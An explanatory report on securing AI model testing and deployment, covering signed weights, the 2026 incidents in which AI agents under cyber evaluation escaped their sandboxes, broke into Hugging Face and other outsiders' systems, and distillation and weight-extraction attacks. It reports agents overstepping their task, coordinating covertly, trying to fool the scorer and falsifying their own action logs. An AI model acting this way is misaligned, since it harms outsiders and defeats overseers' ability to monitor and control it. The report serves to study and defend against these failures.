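The model under test may do this itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for information about their own test. The grader should therefore run on a separate machine that the model cannot reach, and should receive the model's answers only after the model has finished working.

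Testers also need trustworthy logs of what the model did. GPT-5.2's recorded reasoning showed how it came up with the unmentioned setting, which a score alone would not have shown. A developer can send logs to storage where people can add entries but not change or delete them, and keep the keys to that storage away from staff whose launch depends on the result. The logs also need to stay confidential, because they contain the test questions and often the answers.

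### Matching the released model to the tested one

Because developers alternate between training and testing, they can easily end up with test results for several slightly different versions of a model. They can tell the versions apart by giving each one a cryptographic fingerprint, like those that identify software in remote attestation. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string.

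The fingerprint shows whether two files are identical, but an attacker who replaces the file may be able to replace the published fingerprint too. The developer therefore signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check the signature, but not to create a new one. The secret key is a valuable target because a thief could use it to sign an altered model, which would then pass every signature check.

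Testers examine more than a model's weights, so a signed list of what they tested should also cover the system prompt, settings, filter versions and tools. Testers should compute each item's cryptographic fingerprint themselves, on the machine that runs the test, because a list the developer makes later cannot prove what the testers examined.

A build record lists the data, code and earlier versions that went into a model before it was tested, which machines did the work and who approved each step, with a signature at every stage. Drug manufacturers keep similar records for each batch so that they know what to recall if an ingredient turns out to be contaminated. If a developer learns that a data source was poisoned, it can use the build record to find which models used that source, but the record cannot confirm that a source nobody suspects is clean.

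These records protect customers only if something enforces them. In a controlled release, the servers load only models with a valid signature, and the release system signs a model only after several people have confirmed that its fingerprint matches the one in the test results. A customer who reaches the model over the internet cannot compute its fingerprint, so they have to trust either the developer or hardware that proves what software it is running.

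### When a tested model changes

Suppose a developer has tested a model and separately signed its weights and a full list of its configuration. The table shows how various changes affect the two signatures and whether the old test results still apply.

| Change after the test | Signature on the weights | Signature on the full configuration | New test needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer copies the model to another data centre | Still matches | Still matches | No |
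| It compresses the weights from 16 bits each to 4 | No longer matches | No longer matches | Yes, of both abilities and safeguards |
| It retrains the model on examples from customers | No longer matches | No longer matches | Yes, and a check of the new data |
| It gives the model a web browser and a command line | Still matches | No longer matches | Yes, of what the model can do with them |
| It loosens a filter | Still matches | No longer matches | Yes, of the safeguards |
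| Outsiders discover a new kind of jailbreak | Still matches | Still matches | Yes, of the safeguards |

Compression can affect some of a model's behaviours differently from others, even when customers get what seems to be the same model, only cheaper to run. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting parts of it. Deleting half of certain components cut the success rate of a backdoor designed to suppress refusals from about 21% to between 7% and 10%. Another backdoor, which made the model's tone strongly negative, worked 46% of the time in the intact models and 61–81% of the time after the researchers deleted 90%, although those models had lost so much general knowledge that they were guessing. No company would sell a model in that state, and storing weights with fewer bits is a different technique from pruning. Still, a developer can't assume that compression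 weakens every behaviour equally.

Retraining calls for more caution because it can add a backdoor. The fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues showed that the new version might refuse the same requests as the old one in every test that lacks the trigger. Repeating the old tests would then not reveal the backdoor, so developers would still need to check where the new training examples came from.

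New tools are the easiest change to miss because they don't alter the weights, so a developer that signs only the weights gets no warning. But with new tools, a model that could previously only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out.

A signature also doesn't show how much a change matters. It stops matching whether someone alters one weight, retrains the model for a month, or saves the same numbers in a different file format. If every mismatch required a full set of tests, engineers would soon look for ways around the rule. A developer needs to decide in advance which changes require which tests, and who can approve an exception.

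### A valid signature on an unsafe model

Integrity controls can show that nothing has changed since a certain point, but not that the model was safe at that point. If an attacker planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data and nobody noticed, the developer will sign the poisoned model, and the integrity controls will ensure that every customer gets an exact copy. Good records would help the developer investigate once somebody had found the problem in another way.

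A model can also have a trigger that no attacker planted. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", which arise when a model learns a false shortcut from its training data, such as expecting cows wherever there is grass. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. The model's fingerprints, signatures and build records would all still be correct, because nobody had tampered with anything.

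## How have safety tests themselves led to security breaches?

Besides protecting their tests from tampering, developers have to keep the tests from harming outsiders. Several times in 2026, models being tested attacked outsiders' real systems. The testers had given the models computers, tools and an instruction to break into something, so the attacks didn't require anyone to steal or hijack a model first.

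### Why tests of hacking skills are risky

To learn what a model could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards, testers switch off the filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. They also give the model a command line, other tools and plenty of time. OpenAI let some of its agents do far more reasoning than its products allow. Many of these tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated system to retrieve a hidden piece of text (the flag).

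These choices make the results more informative, but they leave containment as the main protection for everyone else. The developer also has to build the containment before it knows how strong it needs to be, because the test is meant to measure what the model can do. Anthropic concluded in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

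OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software during a hacking test could reduce their tendency to attack the surrounding systems more than 100-fold.

### The test behind the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible.

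Each agent worked in a "sandbox", a separate virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. Agents on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. But all the sandboxes could connect to an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service could connect to the internet to fetch them. Many sandboxes also used the same login for it. The isolation therefore depended on this service having no serious flaws, but it had several, including some that its maker did not know about.

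The table shows the agents' actions alongside what people noticed at the time. It draws on accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| **May** | Left notes for one another in the package service, then reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
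| **26–27 June** | Gained administrator control of the service | An alert led responders to the test, and they let it continue |
| **4–5 July** | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover and rebuilt the service |
| **8 July** | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| **10 July** | Found 14 working Hugging Face logins that were exposed online | OpenAI did not notice |
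| **11–13 July** | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| **16–17 July** | Continued to attack OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| **19 July** | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate |
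| **20–21 July** | Lost access as OpenAI stopped the tests | OpenAI linked the two incidents, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. By 27 June, its responders had traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and seen that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

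### Seven hundred agents

METR's investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research studied what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These 1,200 sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

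The agents divided the work among themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments and appointed others as recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". These few refusals did little to protect Hugging Face because hundreds of other agents were willing to continue.

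The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network and its staff messaging system. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

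Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through software that uses AI to sort security alerts. It then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off such safeguards for the attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

OpenAI's own alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI staff linked the agents to the attack when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach.

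### What the agents were looking for

On the motive, OpenAI emphasises agents looking up solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues at METR think the attack had more to do with learning how the automatic scorer worked than with stealing answers.

Their explanation fits the order of events better. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped to learn how to deceive it from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could probably have submitted the flags on the first evening and passed. OpenAI acknowledges that the attack did not improve their scores.

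The agents were trying to cheat on a test. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This makes deliberate sabotage less likely, but a company whose credentials had been taken would still have suffered a breach.

The trouble came largely from tasks that may have had no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Keeping the answers offline might have been enough if the agents had only wanted answers, but a developer could reduce the temptation here by removing broken tasks and giving agents credit for reporting that a task looks impossible.

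Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases the researchers saw were small trials aimed at the scorer, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones. A developer investigating an incident therefore needs records from systems that the agents cannot reach, such as network equipment.

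### Tests at Irregular and UK AISI

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments run by Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real and continued the attack.

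In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. In a third exercise, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped on its own once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement in its newer models, though it warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Anthropic's false statement about internet access may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the test.

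In a similar accident at the firm Irregular, an OpenAI model attacked a real website because the site's address matched that of a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular has told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers, and Meta and Google have also had cases involving Irregular.

UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named some systems that they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran the exercise 122 times with models from several developers. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, in one case reusing a login token that another developer's agent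 had left in public. UK AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

| Test | Why the models had internet access | Effect on outsiders | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's own ExploitGym runs** | The agents exploited flaws in a shared service | A break-in at Hugging Face and misuse of accounts elsewhere | Hugging Face, by 13 July |
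| **Anthropic's models at Irregular** | Misconfiguration | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic, up to three months later |
| **OpenAI's model at Irregular** | Misconfiguration | A break-in at one website | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
| **Several developers' models at UK AISI** | The testers allowed it | 19 unsanctioned actions, with no known harm | UK AISI, within about three days |

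Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of UK AISI's runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable because UK AISI counted failed attempts. By Anthropic's measure, UK AISI's total would apparently be zero. UK AISI also noticed unusual data transfers while the test was still running and contained the incident in about an hour. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and the two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing.

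Testers can often prevent accidents like those at Irregular by checking before the test starts whether the machines can reach the internet. That check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the direct connection was closed but the agents found another route. OpenAI needed further barriers behind the package service, and someone with the authority and information to stop the test.

### Pauses, restarts and a second escape

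Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It moved the model's weights into restricted storage.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Hugging Face incident was one reason. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also points to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

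OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for risky work, with two separate layers of network control around them. It also requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff must pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false, provided the system had rated it as serious enough.

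OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour with hindsight, and the next incident may look different.

In September, OpenAI proposed writing safety arguments before large training runs. Writing one would have been useful in July if it had required someone to list every service the agents could reach and explain what would happen if one of those services failed.

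Another escape happened the same month, despite the summer's work, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the improved environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown flaws and configuration mistakes that OpenAI then fixed. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, the company said it had found no way out that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or routes that the monitors would notice only after an agent had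 used them.

On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Much of this activity was probably less serious than a break-in, but the number suggests that Hugging Face was far from the only outside organisation affected.

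### How much access should outside testers have?

The October review is a good argument for outside testing, because outsiders found weaknesses in systems that OpenAI had good reason to examine closely. Outside testers complain that they usually get too little time and access, and some want to start while a model is still in training. The Hugging Face investigation gives an idea of what they might miss.

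OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. Each return visit substantially changed their understanding of the incident. For example, they learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was part of an agent's name. They still could not question the research model, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

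Developers have a security reason to keep outside testers' access short and narrow. A tester may need a model without safeguards, and anyone who steals that tester's login gets access to the same model. Testers also see confidential details they could disclose, and some use their own networks, which the developer cannot inspect as easily as its own. The accidents at Irregular show that testers' networks are a realistic concern. Anthropic now wants its testing suppliers to meet the same monitoring and protection standards as its internal systems.

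The security objection to admitting outside testers is weaker when many people already have access. Suppose each account has a 1% chance per year of being compromised, an invented figure, independently of the others. If 20 outside testers were the only users, the chance of at least one compromised account in a year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If 200 employees already had the same access, the chance would be 87% without the testers and 89% with them. A developer that gives hundreds of its own staff an unrestricted model therefore has a weak security argument against admitting 20 more people under the same controls.

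Testers could get deeper access more safely by working on the developer's machines. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI checked their report before publication. They could therefore see a great deal while taking little information away. But OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from a report about its own failure. As one safeguard, the investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, no redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions. They also admit that they held back somewhat when editing, because they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

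A permanent test facility could improve on this arrangement. Testers would work in a closed part of the developer's network, each with a personal login that expired when the job ended. They could run the model without safeguards for weeks, but a limit on outgoing data would keep them from removing large files. An independent reviewer could settle disputes over redactions, so that the developer could protect trade secrets without controlling the findings. The facility would require money and staff time, and smaller test organisations might need help with the expense.

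Tests that have to run elsewhere need rules agreed in advance. After the incidents at Irregular and UK AISI, OpenAI began reviewing how it and its testers decide on a test's scope, internet access, credential handling, monitoring and conditions for stopping. The July incidents suggest that testers should check that fictional targets do not share names with real ones, tell the model truthfully what it can reach, give every run its own credentials, and have someone watching who can end the test without asking permission.

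Internet access is the hardest of these to settle, because a capable model tested without it can look weaker than it would be in an attacker's hands. *Securing our frontier model training environment* outlines OpenAI's new approach, which relies on offline environments. For some work, OpenAI provides stored copies of web pages, so agents can read documentation without contacting the sites. This should be enough for most tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws. Testers would learn less about attacks that depend on live services, such as opening accounts or renting servers. To measure those, they would have to simulate the services or accept some risk to outsiders.

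## How can a model be copied or misused through the product, without stealing its weights?

Outside testers use a model by agreement with its developer. Other people can get something valuable from a model without an agreement or access to its weights, because every model in service must produce outputs for its users.

An outsider might use a model that the developer has restricted to a few customers. They might also copy some of its abilities by distillation (training another model on its answers), or extract part of its weights through many queries. The table compares what an outsider gains in each case with what they would gain by stealing all the weights.

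| What the outsider does | What they gain | What they lack compared with a thief | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses a restricted model** | Answers from the real model while the access lasts | A copy to keep and retrain | Cut off the access |
| **Distils a model** | Another model with some of the same abilities | Abilities that the chosen questions did not draw out | Stop further copying, but not recover the answers |
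| **Extracts weights through queries** | Facts about the design, or a small part of the weights | A model that runs | Change the interface so that the method fails |
| **Steals the weights** | The complete model | Nothing, given enough computers to run it | Almost nothing |

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In tests, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers and written programs to exploit them. Anthropic therefore offered it only for defensive work, under Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions about 40 further organisations. Anthropic wanted them to repair flaws in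 important software before attackers had a similar model.

A handful of people in a private online forum were already using Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group used this person's access and guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices. Information about those practices had leaked in an earlier breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train models. Mercor's attackers had got in through an open-source tool called LiteLLM, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

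The group used the model regularly for the next two weeks and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members reportedly stuck to harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and Tom's Hardware says they did so to avoid detection by Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

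Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, it added that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems. It did not mention the guess, the number of users or the other models in these statements.

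If the reports are right, the vendor's system let someone with a valid login use a model just because they knew where to find it. Checking each login against a list of the models it was allowed to use would have blocked that person even if they guessed the location correctly.

Anthropic had chosen its launch partners carefully, but people could also reach the model from a contractor's system, so the restriction depended on the contractor's controls. The attack also exploited a breach at a different supplier. A developer that restricts a release therefore has to know which suppliers' systems can reach the model and what each supplier's staff can do with their logins.

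The chosen partners were also a risk. David Lindner, who heads information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have got in. The case doesn't show that, because the group started with a contractor's login, which an outsider would first have to obtain. But a state could well do that by bribing a contractor's employee or planting one, and it would have kept its access secret, whereas this group demonstrated its access to Bloomberg.

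### How distillation works

Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a rival's model against its terms of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how this works in practice:

1. The company gets accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers buy it from proxy services, which resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.
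2. Its engineers choose questions in areas where they want their own model to improve, such as programming or the use of software tools. They send many variations, so that the answers cover the area well.
3. They collect the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
4. They train their own model to produce similar answers. Alternatively, they have the stronger model set tasks and grade the weaker model's attempts, and use the grades in reinforcement learning.

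The reasoning is especially useful because it shows the weaker model how to get from a question to an answer. Anthropic says DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write out the steps that led to them.

Distilling a model gives a company less than stealing its weights would. The new model learns mainly what its makers thought to ask the original about, and its own size and design limit how much it can learn. The original's safeguards also still apply, so a distiller can't simply collect dangerous answers that the original refuses to give. But the distilled model probably won't inherit those safeguards, because its makers wanted to copy the original's skills, not its refusals. It may then use those skills to answer requests that the original would have refused.

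A distiller also needs continued access to keep up with new models. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 September it made much larger allegations, saying it had disrupted attacks by seven Chinese developers in eight months. The September figures below come from The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026), The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*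 (2026).

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| **Moonshot AI** | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | Accused of secretly running a proxy service |
| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Over 12 million, in 14 days of July |

Alibaba's campaign used about 3,500 accounts, averaging roughly 43,000 exchanges each, or 470 a day. The accounts in the February report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges in total. The number of fraudulent accounts is therefore a poor guide to how much a company has copied. According to Exame, the Alibaba accounts all used the same fixed instruction to draw out Claude's reasoning, which allowed Anthropic to treat them as a single campaign.

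Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent some of their own customers' live conversations to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if their own models had produced them, and kept the exchanges for training. This would have given them realistic questions without having to write them. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 customer requests in one 10-day period. Some customers' secrets ended up on Anthropic's servers as a result, including working login details for a Russian government database. Another company, SenseTime, allegedly used transcripts of Claude's answers that it had bought from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts needs no accounts of its own, so Anthropic could miss this kind of copying even if it monitored its accounts perfectly.

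Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

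None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. The three accused in February had not replied when TechInformed covered that announcement. China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, said that American companies use distillation too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports. In July, the ministry had already rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

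### How much did the answers help?

The evidence that Chinese companies have distilled American models is fairly strong. Helen Toner, a researcher on US–China competition and former OpenAI board member, said so to a US Senate committee in April (Toner 2026). Just Security notes that as early as 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Anthropic says it used details attached to requests to its own models to trace some to particular DeepSeek researchers and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has described those details but not published them, so outsiders have to trust its account.

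It is much less clear how much ability the Chinese models gained this way. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outperformed several leading American ones at programming. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

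Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers replied that nobody had produced evidence of distillation, and that some credited K3's technical innovations. K3's tendency to call itself Claude suggests that it was trained on Claude's answers. But those answers are all over the web, so Moonshot could have collected some by accident, and the tendency doesn't show how much they improved the model.

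The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of what a company gained, because it measures only how hard the company tried. The amounts are large enough to matter. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's campaign collected about 150 billion tokens, more than half the amount used to train the largest models in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments. But measuring how much those tokens improved a model would require training the same model with and without them, which only the accused companies could do.

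The agencies' account also has a problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but they don't say so.

Both sides also have a stake in this dispute. Anthropic competes with these companies and cites their distillation as a reason to keep restricting chip exports to China. I think distillation probably saved the companies time and money, particularly in programming and agent work, where they concentrated their questions. The public evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that most of their models' ability comes from it.

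### Extracting a layer in 2024

Distillation copies what a model does. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that customers could also recover some of the weights of commercial models.

A language model's last layer takes a list of numbers, which represents the text so far, and turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the list has 1,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Each prompt produces 50,000 scores, but all are mixtures of the same 1,000 numbers. After collecting the scores for 1,000 sufficiently different prompts, an attacker can write the scores for any further prompt as a combination of the earlier ones. The attacker can find the length of the list, known as the model's width, by counting how many such prompts it takes to reach this point.

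Each list of scores is *s* = *Wx*, where *x* is the internal list of length *h* and *W* is the last layer. A matrix made of more than *h* score lists has rank *h*. Factorising that matrix gives *W*, except for an unknown *h* × *h* change of coordinates.

OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. By raising the scores of a few tokens at a time, the researchers could make each token appear in the results and reconstruct the full list of scores. They recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

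The researchers told the companies about the attack before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make it harder. One simple defence is to stop customers from combining adjustable scores with detailed probabilities.

The attack recovered only a small part of a model. In a model with a width of 10,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a trillion weights, the last layer would contain a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. The method doesn't work on the layers below, because customers never see their outputs directly and their calculations are not simple mixtures. A rival could learn something about a model's size this way, but could not run the model. Getting a little information was cheap, but nobody had publicly shown how to get the rest, which may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about extraction.

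### Finding distillers among ordinary customers

A single distillation request can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, so a developer has to look at patterns across accounts as well as individual requests.

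Identity checks are a first barrier. If opening an account requires only an email address and a payment card, a proxy service can open thousands. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because proxy services exploited those routes most often.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. They work well against someone with one account. At 470 exchanges a day, a single account would have needed almost 900 years to match Alibaba's alleged total. With 3,500 accounts, it took three months. Rate limits therefore achieve little against someone with many accounts unless the developer can tell which accounts belong together.

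Developers can link accounts through shared payment methods, network addresses, identical wording and synchronised timing. The agencies' warning signs also include accounts that work around the clock without the usual human pauses, and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately (summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). Each sign has innocent explanations. For example, a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight would show round-the-clock activity, and perhaps also reach maximum usage soon after subscribing.

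Many developers hide a model's raw reasoning from customers and show at most a summary, which makes the answers less useful for training. Distillers have tried to get around this. DeepSeek requested imagined reasoning, and Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Technical faults can also expose hidden reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers move reasoning traces between models, potentially making distillation cheaper.

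Banning an account helps only until the proxy service replaces it. Distillers also spread their requests over several developers and cloud platforms, so each company sees only part of a campaign. The Insider reported that in April 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share data on attempted copying. A payment card or network address that one company has linked to a distiller can then help the others find related accounts.

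The agencies also recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. This makes what the distillers collect less valuable without alerting them that they need new accounts. They may notice anyway, because people running the more advanced campaigns check the quality of answers for signs of such measures, according to NSA, CISA and FBI.

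### What monitoring costs honest users

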